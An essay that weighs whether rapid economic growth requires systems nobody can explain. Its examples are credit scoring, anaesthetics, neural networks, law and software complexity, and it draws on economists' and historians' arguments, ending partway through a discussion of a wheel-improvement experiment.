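# Whether Systems Nobody Understands Are the Price of Rapid Economic Growth

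## What it means for a system to be inscrutable, and for that to be a cost of growth

A system is inscrutable when no person or group can explain or predict its behaviour from its workings well enough for the purpose at hand. The opposite is a legible system, where somebody can explain how the results come about. Modern economies run on machines, software, markets and supply chains that few people understand in depth. Several writers, including the economist Tyler Cowen, the computer designer Danny Hillis and the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman, expect human understanding to fall further behind. Whether rapid economic growth has to bring this loss of understanding is a separate question, on which opinion falls into roughly three groups.

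One view is that people must accept inscrutability if they want rapid economic growth. An essay published by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) makes a similar case using shoes. When a cobbler bought leather from a tanner across town, one person could see and understand nearly everything that went into a pair. But cobblers could never have made shoes in today's quantities. Machines now make them, using materials and ideas from dozens of places. The specialisation that makes each producer more productive also leaves an economy whose details are "impossible for any human mind to comprehend".

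Others accept that there are gains but doubt that they last. If nobody can explain a system, nobody can predict how it will fail. These critics expect instability when systems are also tightly coupled, so that a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Instability here means sudden, large losses of output or function that spread.

The remaining view is that lasting growth comes from understanding more. Emma Engström, a researcher at the Swedish institute IFFS, defends it in the interview *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw*. She draws on Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics and traces progress since the Enlightenment to people asking why things worked as well as whether they did. In her example, knowing only that scissors cut gives someone no basis for improving them, but a person who knows that they cut by leverage can design a better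 pair with longer handles.

The shoe argument and the scissors argument are partly compatible, because an engineer can understand and improve one stitching machine even if nobody understands the whole shoe trade. The arguments conflict over machines that their own engineers cannot explain, and most of the dispute is about how common and how valuable such machines are.

### What the definition takes in and leaves out

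A system is more complex the more parts it has and the more ways those parts affect one another. Complexity often makes a system inscrutable, but engineers keep very complex machines understandable by making them modular. Parts interact strongly within a module but only through a few fixed connections between modules, so a person can understand one module without knowing how the others work inside.

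How much complexity a person can manage also depends on its form. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, list four properties that affect how easily people can understand a statistical model. In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model makes no sudden jumps. Dimensionality is the number of variables. If they interact, the model gets harder to understand quickly as their number grows, because *n* variables can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Twelve variables make 66 pairs and 250 make 31,125.

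Selbst and Barocas then borrow a minimum test of understanding from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which is whether a person can work out in their head what the model would do with given inputs. They call a model inscrutable if it is too complex for that. This report uses a slightly looser test. Nobody could run a large payroll program in their head, but its programmers can explain any payslip it prints, which is enough for most purposes.

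Unpredictability is also distinct from inscrutability. Anyone can understand why a lottery machine's numbers are unpredictable. People have also long used experience to predict things they could not explain, which is why the definition includes the words "from its workings". Some systems also behave idiosyncratically, in ways that depend on their particular details and history and that general rules do not predict. A mechanic who has maintained one old engine for twenty years may know quirks that no manual describes.

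The remaining cases are those where some people understand a system and others do not. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, identified three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and states may keep their methods secret. The public may lack the skill to read code or mathematics. Or the opacity may come from the scale and workings of the method itself, when a program has learned its own rules from data and applies them to more variables than anyone can follow. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or hiring a specialist addresses lack of skill, but these remedies don't help much when the opacity comes from the method.

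Selbst and Barocas adapt Burrell's scheme and use "inscrutability" only for rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". They add that secrecy and lack of skill are nothing new. A firm may hide its method to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it, whether a computer or a clerk applies the rules. In this report, a system is inscrutable only if the opacity comes from the method itself. Burrell wrote about machine learning, but the same condition can arise in a market or a drug.

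### A pencil, a credit score, an anaesthetic and a neural network

Read (1958) claimed in *I, Pencil* that no single person knew how to make a pencil, although the United States produced about one and a half billion a year. The cedar came from northern California and Oregon, and the graphite from Ceylon. A factory mixed the graphite with clay from Mississippi and baked the mixture for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The eraser's erasing ingredient was made from rape-seed oil and sulphur chloride. Read wrote that even the president of the pencil company contributed only a tiny bit of the know-how.

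Read was right, but the pencil is still legible, because somebody knows how each step he listed works. Anyone who questioned the right few hundred people would get a full account. Without the words "or group" in the definition, nearly every factory-made object would count as inscrutable, and the claim that growth requires inscrutability would be true but trivial. Read's own point was that nobody needs the full account, because free exchange coordinates people who each know a little. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued much the same about dispersed knowledge. AIER's essay adds that entrepreneurs keep trying new ways to do each task, and nobody can foresee which will succeed. This makes the details of the pencil trade's future unpredictable, but people can still understand how pencils are made.

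Germany offers an unusually good example of a secret credit score because the secret recently came out. SCHUFA is a private credit agency with data on some 68 million people. Its head, Tanja Birkholz, said in a talk reported by the University of Hohenheim that the algorithm was secret because disclosure would help competitors. This is the deliberate kind of opacity Burrell describes. The scoring was also complicated. SCHUFA had more than 50 different scores, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, an account of the agency's plans for a replacement. Applying for a credit card at a new bank could involve six interacting factors, and when customers asked about the effect of a new contract, SCHUFA could tell them only that it depended on the individual case.

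The old scores still do not meet the test for inscrutability. SCHUFA's statisticians had built them with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event, and could explain what each factor did. Borrowers did not understand the scores because of secrecy and their own lack of skill. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a right to see a "complex mathematical formula" on the ground that consumers could not follow it.

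In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score. The lawyer Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the agency replaced about 250 data attributes with twelve criteria. SCHUFA awards points for each criterion and adds them up to give a score from 100 to 999. A borrower with no payment problems on file gets 264 points for that alone, while one who has just settled a bad debt gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. People can now calculate their own scores, which SCHUFA attributes to the simpler model as well as to its disclosure.

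People still complained. The German consumer federation vzbv collected cases from advice centres between March and May for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). One man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts scored 695 and felt wronged. Another customer lost points for switching to cheaper providers. A third asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Some complained that SCHUFA still answered specific questions with general remarks, which is the same opacity as before. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are.

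The customer who asked about his flat could see the rule but found no sense in it. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive rather than inscrutable, because people can follow the model but cannot sensibly explain why the statistical relationship holds. In conference slides from before the launch, Blasek (2025) asked whether borrowers have moved from one black box into the next if the agency can justify a criterion only with "our statistics say so". Under the definition used here they have not, at least when it comes to working out a score, but her concern still applies to judging whether the score is fair.

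General anaesthetics are a harder case, because no one is hiding anything. Surgeons have relied on them since William Morton's success with ether in 1846, and *Windows to Consciousness* puts the number of patients at over 300 million a year. Theories of how the drugs work came later and kept changing. Work by Meyer and Overton around 1900 prompted the lipid theory, which held that the drugs act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Researchers later turned to proteins, particularly the ion channels in those membranes, and then to whole neural circuits. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* says it is still unclear which molecular targets matter most for the clinical effect, and *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* lists several possible mechanisms and calls for more work on how the drugs make patients unconscious.

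Anaesthetists manage by checking, which means establishing that a result is correct and may not require understanding how it came about. They know from long experience what a dose does, and they watch the patient. This is enough for routine surgery, but it works less well for questions that observation cannot settle. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, warns that a patient who neither responds nor remembers anything afterwards may still have had some experience, particularly under ketamine. To rule that out, doctors would need to know more about how anaesthetics work.

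So the anaesthetic is inscrutable for some purposes and good enough for others. Its inscrutability is also a matter of degree, and research has reduced it. Kordas can now describe how propofol restricts communication across the brain without silencing it. Even a simple product can be inscrutable in use. Ether is a small molecule, but it acts on the brain, which nobody fully understands.

A large neural network is a program that makes predictions using up to billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, which it sets by training on examples. Its engineers can read every parameter and repeat the arithmetic exactly, but they still cannot explain how the numbers produce most of what a large network does. Secrecy need not be the cause, since some developers publish all the parameters, and more technical training would not help, since these engineers are already the specialists. One reason, Selbst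 and Barocas note, is that a network may construct features that match no human concept. Engström adds that transformers, the design behind today's language models, improve as they take on more parameters, so capability and complexity rise together.

Of the four cases, this one fits the definition most clearly. Engström calls the incomprehensibility inherent, which is more than anyone has established, but the definition requires only that nobody can explain the system now. The need for an explanation also depends on how the system is used. She accepts that a network's accurate weather forecast has value without one, and anyone can check the forecast by waiting a day. But an applicant contesting a loan refusal needs reasons, as does a meteorologist who wants to learn something about the weather.

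### How much growth is at stake

Growth here means the yearly rise in output per person. Small differences in the rate matter because they compound. At a constant rate *g*, output per person doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 35 years at 2 per cent and 18 at 4 per cent. Over seventy years, output per person grows fourfold at 2 per cent and almost sixteenfold at 4 per cent.

A demand for legible systems could lower the level of an economy's output or slow its growth. If it left output per person permanently 5 per cent lower but growth stayed at 2 per cent a year, people would reach any given income about two and a half years late. If it cut annual growth to 1.5 per cent, output per person would take 47 years to double instead of 35. After seventy years it would be 29 per cent lower than with 2 per cent growth, and the gap would still be widening.

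Evidence that an opaque tool outperforms a legible one by a few per cent helps in estimating the one-off loss, but it reveals little about the growth rate unless the tool also speeds up later improvements. Engström's scissors suggest the opposite effect, since an opaque tool might raise output today but leave the next inventor with less to work from.

### Four senses of "necessary"

A cost of growth is necessary if no available path to the same growth avoids it. Inscrutability can be such a cost only if inscrutable systems raise growth and their inscrutability does harm. The AIER essay gives little weight to the second condition, since it presents the economy's complexity as what makes consumers' lives simple. Engström names two harms, decisions that people cannot contest and knowledge that nobody can build on. Critics who worry about fragility would add instability. Even if both conditions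 hold, "necessary" can mean at least four things, and evidence that inscrutability is necessary in one sense is often weak evidence that it is necessary in another.

The strongest claim is that inscrutability is technically necessary because no legible system can do the job at all. One legible system that does the job equally well refutes this for that job. Proving it is much harder, because a failure to find a legible method may only mean that few people looked. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that choosing a model that people can interpret may in some instances, in medicine and elsewhere, mean choosing a less accurate one. This trade-off establishes technical necessity only where the less accurate model falls short of what the job requires.

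More often, the claim is that a legible system could do the job but would cost more or arrive later. SCHUFA's reform is a small example. André Muhle, who heads the agency's department for decision strategies, told heise online that newer data on how people borrow would by themselves have clearly improved the score, but that dropping factors that were hard to explain cancelled the improvement. SCHUFA therefore expected roughly its old accuracy. Muhle didn't say how large the lost improvement was. SCHUFA says that tests by its corporate customers confirm the new score's accuracy, which is some evidence, though hardly independent. The score was also late. The project had been running since 2022 and Birkholz aimed for the market by the end of 2024, but consumers didn't get the score until March 2026. Nothing shows that simplification caused the delay.

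To refute the claim that opaque systems are economically necessary, someone would have to show legible systems that match them in total cost and timing. That total must include the cost of building the system and of errors, repairs and disputes. Comparisons of predictive accuracy alone leave most of this out.

Competition can also make opaque systems necessary. A lender may find a legible credit score good enough but still fear that a rival will use a more accurate, opaque one to attract the safest borrowers. If enough rivals do so, opaque systems replace legible ones, even where society would lose little without them. Firms that use legible systems and stay competitive for years against rivals with opaque ones would be evidence against this necessity. So would a rule that required every competitor to use legible systems and left growth unchanged.

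The German figures are suggestive at best. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its industry scores now use the new one, and the agency expects around 50 per cent of all customers to do so by the end of 2026. But the old scores will remain available alongside the new one only until the end of 2028, and banks need their supervisor's approval to switch, so these figures reflect a managed changeover more than competition between the scores. Huertas also advises lenders to consider whether they need their own models alongside the simpler score. A lender that used both could show customers a score they can understand while basing its decisions on its own model.

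Competitive necessity is the easiest of the four for governments to remove, since a law can take away the advantage that drives it. European court rulings on automated credit decisions pushed SCHUFA towards disclosure in this way. But a law applies only within its jurisdiction, so a country whose trading partners permit opaque systems may face the same pressure as the cautious lender.

The mildest claim is that people have to use some things before they understand them, and that understanding follows. Either half could be wrong on its own. Technologies that grew out of an existing theory are evidence against the need for use to come first, while those that remain unexplained after long use are evidence against understanding following. Anaesthesia supports the claim about use but only partly supports the claim about understanding, because the lipid theory came half a century after Morton's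 ether, and the explanation is still incomplete after 180 years.

Whether inscrutability is temporary also depends on how fast people replace the systems they are trying to explain. If an explanation takes twenty years and a new generation of the technology arrives every five, researchers will finish explaining each generation only after it has gone out of use. The economy would then always rely on some systems that nobody yet understood, unless what researchers learned about the old generation carried over to the new.

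## Why complex systems are expected to become harder to understand

Arbesman, Hillis and Cowen all expect systems that nobody can explain to become more common, but they have different systems in mind. Arbesman thinks ordinary engineering makes software and infrastructure incomprehensible as they grow and age. Hillis is interested in machines produced by trial and selection, which no designer ever understood. Cowen writes about science, including his own field of economics, where he sees methods that predict well replacing theories that people can follow.

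### Old parts, connections and exceptions

On 8 July 2015 United Airlines grounded its planes because of a computer problem, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and the website of the *Wall Street Journal* went down. Arbesman (2016), in *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil*, an extract from his book *Overcomplicated*, thinks buggy software "that no one fully grasped" was a more likely cause than the cyberattack many people suspected. He expects more such days, because certain forces make technology incomprehensible "no matter what we do".

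*The Rise of the Kluges* (Alexander, 2016), a review of the book, describes three of these forces. One is accretion, the piling of new features and layers on old ones. A bank that wants to offer payments by phone will usually connect the new service to its existing ledger program, since replacing that program is expensive and risky. After a few decades, the people who wrote the program have retired, and their successors may keep a piece of code only because they don't know what would stop working without it.

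Engineers also connect systems to one another, and the number of possible interactions rises much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. Some faults appear only when three parts interact, and 1,000 parts can form more than 166 million groups of three.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that any part may affect any other, which modular design is meant to prevent. If each of 1,000 parts connects to only six others, there are 3,000 connections to understand, and doubling the number of parts only doubles the connections.

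The remaining force is the edge case, a rare event that a system must still handle, such as 29 February in a payroll program. Programmers often handle one by adding an exception to the general rule. Exceptions can combine, and if each either applies or doesn't, *n* exceptions allow 2^*n* combinations. Thirty exceptions allow about 1.07 billion, which a computer running a thousand tests a second could check in about twelve days. With fifty, the same computer would need about 36,000 years. *It's Complicated* (2016) quotes a podcast speaker who suggests that details might make up most of the kinds of behaviour a system can show. If so, much of what an old system does is idiosyncratic, and a simple model that leaves out the details will miss most of the system's behaviour.

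Alexander illustrates the change with two investigations. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a committee traced the disaster to O-ring seals that had lost their flexibility in the cold. Two decades later, people died in Toyotas that had apparently accelerated out of control. Outside experts examined the software for a lawsuit against the company. By Alexander's account, they blamed at least some of the deaths on unpredictable interactions between pieces of software, with no single part at fault. Two cases can't establish a trend, and a finding made for a lawsuit carries less weight than one from an independent inquiry. If the experts were right, people could still work out what had gone wrong in the Toyotas, though only afterwards.

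One of Arbesman's anecdotes raises a similar doubt. In 1977 Thomas Homer-Dixon, later a professor, visited a particle accelerator in Strasbourg and asked whether anybody understood the entire machine. A scientist told him that nobody did completely. But the staff may well have understood it between them, which would make it legible under the definition used here. People have also long depended on things that no group could explain. Farmers relied on the ecology of their soil, and merchants on markets, for thousands of years before anyone could say much about how either worked. Arbesman answers that computers changed the situation, because a single program can have millions of lines and such programs now run inside cars, phones and financial markets. That is a good reason to expect more inscrutable systems, but we can't infer from it how many there are.

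The claim that this will happen whatever people do is harder to defend. Alexander agrees with Arbesman that simplifying a system already in use is "next to impossible", but SCHUFA simplified its credit score. *Are freedom and complexity incompatible?* (2017) raises another objection, that Arbesman ignores complexity people create on purpose. Governments and companies may complicate a policy or product to keep control, extract money or prevent change. The essay compares some of the added complexity in modern cars to the tail fins of the 1950s, which were expensive and useless. Growth can't require this kind of complexity, since society could remove it without losing output.

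Arbesman is fairly cheerful. He recommends studying technology as biologists study living things, by experiment and patient observation, and becoming comfortable with never understanding it completely. A review reposted by BINUS University sums up his advice as "just get over it". Alexander accepts much of this but thinks it undervalues theory. Newton did not know what caused gravity, but he found a law that explained both a falling stone and the motion of the planets. Legibility requires only a theory like his, incomplete but good enough for the purpose.

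### Machines that nobody designed

Hillis designed the Connection Machine, an early computer with thousands of processors working at once. His essay *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement* (2016) argues that people used to make progress by taking things apart and now make it by putting things together. His clearest example is simulated evolution. A program generates many designs, scores each one on a test, combines the best and adds random changes, then repeats the process over many generations. Nobody needs to understand why the winning designs score well. Hillis says a motorcycle chassis evolved this way will look more like a pelvic bone than a bicycle frame.

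Researchers evolved some early walking machines on the Connection Machine. Computers store many numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, and the walking machines relied on an obscure rounding error in the computer's arithmetic unit. The programmers hadn't known about the error. An engineer would have avoided or corrected it, but selection favors whatever scores well, even if it depends on a fault in the equipment.

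Hillis could tell this story only because somebody eventually worked out what the machines were doing, so people can come to understand an evolved design after the fact. The story also casts some doubt on his suggestion that such designs may share some of the robustness of living things, because a machine that depends on one computer's rounding error may fail on another.

Hillis's deeper reason for expecting evolved designs to resist explanation is that their parts may not have specific purposes. Engineers divide a job into functions and assign parts to them, so it makes sense to ask what a part is for. Selection involves no such division. A line in an evolved program might contribute to several tasks at once, and Hillis thinks the idea that it has a specific purpose is "probably ill-formed". A patient investigator may recover the purpose of code in an old bank ledger from documents or a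 retired programmer. This isn't possible for an evolved program, because nobody wrote its lines for a purpose.

Neural networks are similar in this respect. The economist Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, says they are opaque largely because training, rather than a developer, produces their decision rules. He also notes that researchers have found some recognisable features in large models. Hillis may therefore overstate the difficulty, at least for learned systems.

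### Cowen on science and economics

Cowen argued in *Average Is Over* (2013) that science is becoming harder to understand. *Will we understand science in the future?* (2013) quotes his three reasons. First, the problems in some fields are becoming more complex and less open to simple, intuitive breakthroughs. Second, scientists are specialising more, as they have for centuries, so each contributes a smaller piece. Third, intelligent machines will soon become formidable researchers themselves.

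Specialisation by itself spreads understanding across more people without destroying it, as with the pencil. Harder problems might leave some things unexplained, though scientists have often found simple explanations for things that once looked hopelessly complicated. The prospect of machine researchers matters more to Cowen's argument, and its effect depends on what the machines produce. His later work describes an "AI Scientist" that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes scientific papers on its findings. He doubts that the papers would get into top journals, but people could still read and dispute them.

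He expected the scientific knowledge that humans retained to be practical, useful for making predictions and improving people's lives. He worried that an educated public shut out from understanding might lose its loyalty to scientific reasoning. That would harm politics and culture first, and might affect growth only later, if voters stopped supporting research.

By 2026 Cowen thought the change had reached economics. *The Marginal Revolution* (Cowen, 2026) traces the rise and decline of marginalism, the idea that value depends on what one more unit of a thing is worth. Water is vital but cheap because most people already have plenty and would pay little for another glass. Economists who work in this style, known as price theory, expect to be able to explain a hypothesis to an educated outsider. Cowen says price theory has lost out in nearly every graduate programme except his own at George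 Mason University. When he asks job candidates price theory questions, well over half the time he doesn't get a really good answer, though most of the candidates come from top departments.

Most of the changes Cowen describes don't make economics impossible to understand. Theorists have moved to harder mathematics. Cowen cites Topkis's theorem, which gives conditions under which the best choice rises as circumstances change, and asks whether he understands it. Other economists do, so the obstacle is the lack of skill that Burrell described. Economists have also turned from theory to data. By one measure Cowen reports, the share of theoretical papers in three leading journals fell by 31.6 percentage points between 1963 and 2011. But empirical papers can be clear, and Cowen says that economists now take far more care over causes than they did a few decades ago. The decline in theoretical papers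 also happened mostly before machine learning became common in the field.

The "theory" that a machine learning algorithm builds from data may contain tens of millions of variables. Cowen reports impressive results in finance and chess from models that contain no theory a person could state.

His example from the courts is more mixed, because it shows that an opaque method doesn't have to make its subject harder to understand. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used 51,751 observations to study how defendants' faces influence judges. The pixels of the mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then looked for features that people could name, and found that judges' decisions depended partly on how well groomed defendants were and how heavy-set their faces looked. Most of the model stayed opaque, but they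 had drawn from it two hypotheses that anyone can understand and test. Economists can also use an opaque model to find where an understandable theory predicts badly, and then fix the theory.

Cowen ends the book by raising what he calls a scarier possibility, that people's intuitions about the economy "were never so strong in the first place" and economists prized intuitive results as a security blanket. This is a conjecture, which he qualifies with "maybe", although he could point to the capital asset pricing model, an intuitive theory of share returns that later data contradicted. If he is right, economists have lost less understanding than they think, because some of it was an illusion. That would weaken the claim that complex systems are becoming harder to understand, since the economy would have been about as hard to understand in 1960 as it is now, and economists would only have noticed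 later.

### Whether a good prediction counts as understanding

William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, accuses Cowen of treating prediction as understanding. Cowen had written that language models gave people new ways to understand complex human systems. In *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), Benzon asks how a language model can help anyone understand language when nobody understands the model. He concludes that Cowen seems to have given up on understanding the world, but admits to some hype of his own.

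Benzon sets out the argument more fully in *Correcting Cowen's misleading presentation large language models* (2026). Economists use causal models, which represent how something produces its effects. Language models are algorithmic, and turn inputs into outputs by a process that remains a mystery. They perform much better than the computer models of the 1960s and 1970s, which researchers based on linguistic theory and understood. "We have purchased performance at the cost of ignorance," Benzon writes, taking the phrase from the late Martin Kay.

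Benzon also argues that language models grew out of earlier work. By 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth had proposed that you can know a word "by the company it keeps", and in the late 1960s Gerard Salton began representing documents as lists of numbers that a computer could compare. The builders of language models inherited these ideas, so they had some notion of why patterns among words would carry meaning, even if they can't say how a trained model uses those patterns. Benzon therefore goes a little far when he says the models reveal almost nothing about language. He grants that they support the idea that some kind of statistical process is involved, which linguists have argued about for decades.

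In *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, the economist Kling recalls a similar, older dispute. Burns and Mitchell, at the National Bureau of Economic Research, tracked the economy through indicators such as pig-iron production. Tjalling Koopmans attacked them in his 1947 essay "Measurement without theory", and his side prevailed for the rest of the century. Kling says Koopmans would be appalled if Cowen is right. The episode also shows that the field can move the other way, since economists then gave up a search for patterns in favour of explicit theory.

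Kling is less hostile to the new methods than Benzon is. He calls marginalism an exercise in logic, whereas he says language models work from patterns and are logical only by accident. But he thinks the models are developing a kind of knowledge, and he notes that their approach often works in programming even though a software engineer wouldn't reason that way.

Brunnermeier defines understanding in a way that makes the disagreement more precise. Someone understands something, relative to a question, if adding correct detail to their representation of it would not change the answer. The question specifies a quantity *a*, a set of interventions under which the answer must still hold, and a tolerance *ε*. A representation *M* counts as understanding if |*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M*′, *i*)| ≤ *ε* for every correct refinement *M*′ and every intervention *i* in the set.

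A model fitted to past data may forecast inflation well as long as the central bank keeps its present policy. Such a model may pass Brunnermeier's test for the question "what will inflation be next month?" but fail it for "what would inflation be if the bank changed its policy?", because people would change their behaviour in response. Cowen's examples mostly concern questions of the first kind, while Benzon wants answers to the second. An intelligible theory can also fail the test if it leaves out details that would overturn its answer.

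The definition doesn't require a person to hold the representation. Brunnermeier thinks a machine can understand something that the people dealing with it can't, and he calls this asymmetric understanding. Such a machine would be inscrutable in the sense used here, however well it understood the matter.

### Law, offices and power grids

The forces Arbesman describes operate well outside software too. *Seek simplicity but distrust it* describes accretion in American law, contrasting the short Constitution with a federal code of many millions of words, where people spend whole careers mastering one narrow part. Legislators add exceptions to tax rules much as programmers add them to code. A benefits office may have to keep old rules for existing claimants and apply new ones to everybody else. In a power grid, companies connect new lines and generators to old ones, and a change in one place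 alters the flow of electricity elsewhere.

But law has a protection that software lacks, because people apply it. If two provisions lead to an absurd result, a clerk can ask a superior, and a court can decide what the provisions mean and give its reasons. A computer executes its instructions even when they combine in a way nobody foresaw. The same number of cross-references therefore does less harm in a statute than in a program. This protection weakens when a government turns its rules into software that decides cases automatically.

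Hillis extends his argument to institutions. A modern corporation coordinates tens of thousands of people, most of whom have never met, and in his view it has goals of its own. Wikipedia is too large and changes too fast for any contributor to read it all. Both are closer to the pencil than to an evolved program, because people can still examine their parts. A manager can ask a department why it does something, though the answer may be incomplete or self-serving, and any reader can open a Wikipedia article and see what it says.

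Evolved and learned systems therefore pose a harder problem than old ones, but the problem occurs in fewer places. It arises in law, administration and infrastructure when people use learned models there, for example to decide which claims to investigate or how to balance the load on a grid. The forecast that the whole economy will become harder to understand thus depends largely on how widely people adopt such models, and much less on the age of existing systems such as the tax code.

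### Counting words, links and dependencies

Ruhl and Katz report in the *Iowa Law Review* that most Americans, many legal scholars and the IRS's own National Taxpayer Advocate think the US tax code is too complex. They then challenge the reader to prove it, which is hard because one must first choose what to measure.

Length is the easiest part of a system's complexity to measure, but it is a poor guide to how hard the system is to understand. By the mid-2010s the US Code, which collects the permanent federal statutes, had more than 22 million words. A telephone directory is also long, but anyone can understand it. Even a program of a few lines can be hard to understand, such as one that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, the program takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.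 Mathematicians worked for decades without proving that every starting number reaches 1.

Counting the links between sections of law comes closer to measuring complexity. The US Code had more than 80,000 such links, or about one for every 275 words. The Living Library summarises a study that followed the Code over time and mapped the network of references in two large reforms, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial law. The study found that interconnected references can add complexity and create the potential for unintended consequences. Learning how often such consequences occur would require examining what happened when officials and courts applied the provisions.

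For software, the obvious equivalent is a dependency count, the number of outside packages a program needs to run. If a program uses ten packages and each of those uses ten more, with none in common, the program depends on 110. A rising count could accompany either more or less understanding. It means more places where a fault could begin and more strangers whose changes could cause one. But it may also mean that programmers are reusing well-tested code, and they can often understand their own program better if they need to know only what a package does.

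Measuring inscrutability would require testing how well people can explain and predict a system's behavior. Researchers could give several tax lawyers the same case and see whether they reach the same answer. They could also ask engineers to predict the effects of a proposed change and record how often the engineers are right, or count the failures that investigators could not explain. Repeating the same measurements over several decades would show whether systems were becoming harder to understand. Arbesman, Hillis and Cowen base their forecasts on mechanisms and examples, which make the trend plausible for software and learned models but do not show how fast it is happening.

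Such tests would also detect improvements in the tools people use to understand complex systems. Although Brunnermeier worries about AI, he expects it to check thousands of laws, regulations and rulings for consistency. If lawyers could confirm the contradictions it found, the legal code might become easier to understand even as it kept getting longer.

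## Whether growth depends on knowing why things work

Systems that are harder to understand would slow growth only if people need to understand things to use and improve them. There is a good case that they often don't. People trade at prices and follow recipes they can't explain, and farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The opposing case comes from economic history. People invented a great deal before 1800, but their incomes hardly grew, and one explanation is that they rarely knew why their inventions worked.

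### Prices, recipes and swarms

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use facts that no single person or office holds in full. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of an idle machine. Such facts change daily, and a planner who combined them into statistics would lose the differences in place and quality that make them useful.

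His answer was the price system, and his example was tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and more expensive. Say a canning firm pays 4 cents for a tin can and could buy a glass jar for 5. If the can goes up to 6 cents, the firm switches to jars, which leaves more tin for buyers who have no good substitute. Glass then gets more expensive too, so its other users buy less. Hardly anyone in this chain learns, or needs to learn, whether a mine closed or demand rose.

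Hayek thought people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it, and that the division of labour depended on it. That makes widespread ignorance a condition of growth, but, as with the pencil, only individuals need be ignorant. Somebody knows that the mine closed, and economists can explain why scarcity raises prices. Hayek claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain valued features of the existing system, such as people's freedom to choose their own work.

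In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes practices that communities follow without anyone knowing the reason for them. Bitter manioc, a staple root in the Amazon, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash them to separate the starch from the fibre, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate symptoms, but people who lived on manioc that was only boiled would slowly poison themselves, and the damage would take years to show. A cook who dropped a step as an experiment would save hours of work, see nobody fall ill, and wrongly conclude that the step was useless.

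Henrich's explanation is that people faithfully copy the methods of successful and respected neighbours, including steps that seem pointless. Useful changes survive because people who adopt them do better and attract imitators. When the Portuguese took manioc to Africa in the sixteenth century, they brought the plant without the Amazonian technique for removing its cyanide, and the cyanide still disables people there.

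But such traditions develop slowly, and the recipe doesn't show which steps matter. Chemists now know that an enzyme in the root helps release the cyanide as a gas. Howard Bradbury used this knowledge to devise a treatment in which a cook wets the flour, spreads it thinly and lets the gas escape over a few hours.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued more broadly in *Out of Control* (1994) that people can't fully control, predict or understand swarm systems such as beehives, ecologies and markets. If A affects B while B affects A, and thousands of other parts do the same, nobody can pick out the cause of a given event. But swarms adapt to changes nobody planned for and keep working when parts fail. Kelly recommended them for jobs that need adaptability, and clockwork systems, in which each part drives the next, for jobs that need strict control. He noted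 that people grow and improve tomatoes without knowing exactly how a tomato cell works, though he granted that understanding would help.

People can give up control of a system and still understand it, though Kelly treats the two losses as if they came together. Internet traffic reroutes around a broken cable without a central controller, which is the kind of adaptability he admired, yet engineers wrote and published the routing rules. His tomato example also proves less than he suggests, because growers did improve tomatoes by selection alone, but that doesn't show whether selection alone could have sustained the pace of modern agriculture.

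### The wheel experiment

In a laboratory in Lille, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could improve a device without understanding it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Only two things determined its speed. Weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre balance could give it a better start.

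The researchers set up 14 chains of five people, mostly students, who worked one after another. Everyone had five tries at making the wheel faster and earned more money for better results. From the second person on, each participant saw the predecessor's last two arrangements and the wheel's speed with each. After their five tries, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win or whether they would tie.

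The average wheel speed on a participant's last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, against a possible maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of 10 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth. Random guessing would have given about 3.3.

In another 14 chains, participants also wrote a short theory for their successors. Speed rose at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 inherited theories, 15 dealt only with how close the weights were to the axle, 17 only with the balance, and six with both. The other 18 were irrelevant. Participants who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying the arrangements that would have taught them about the other.

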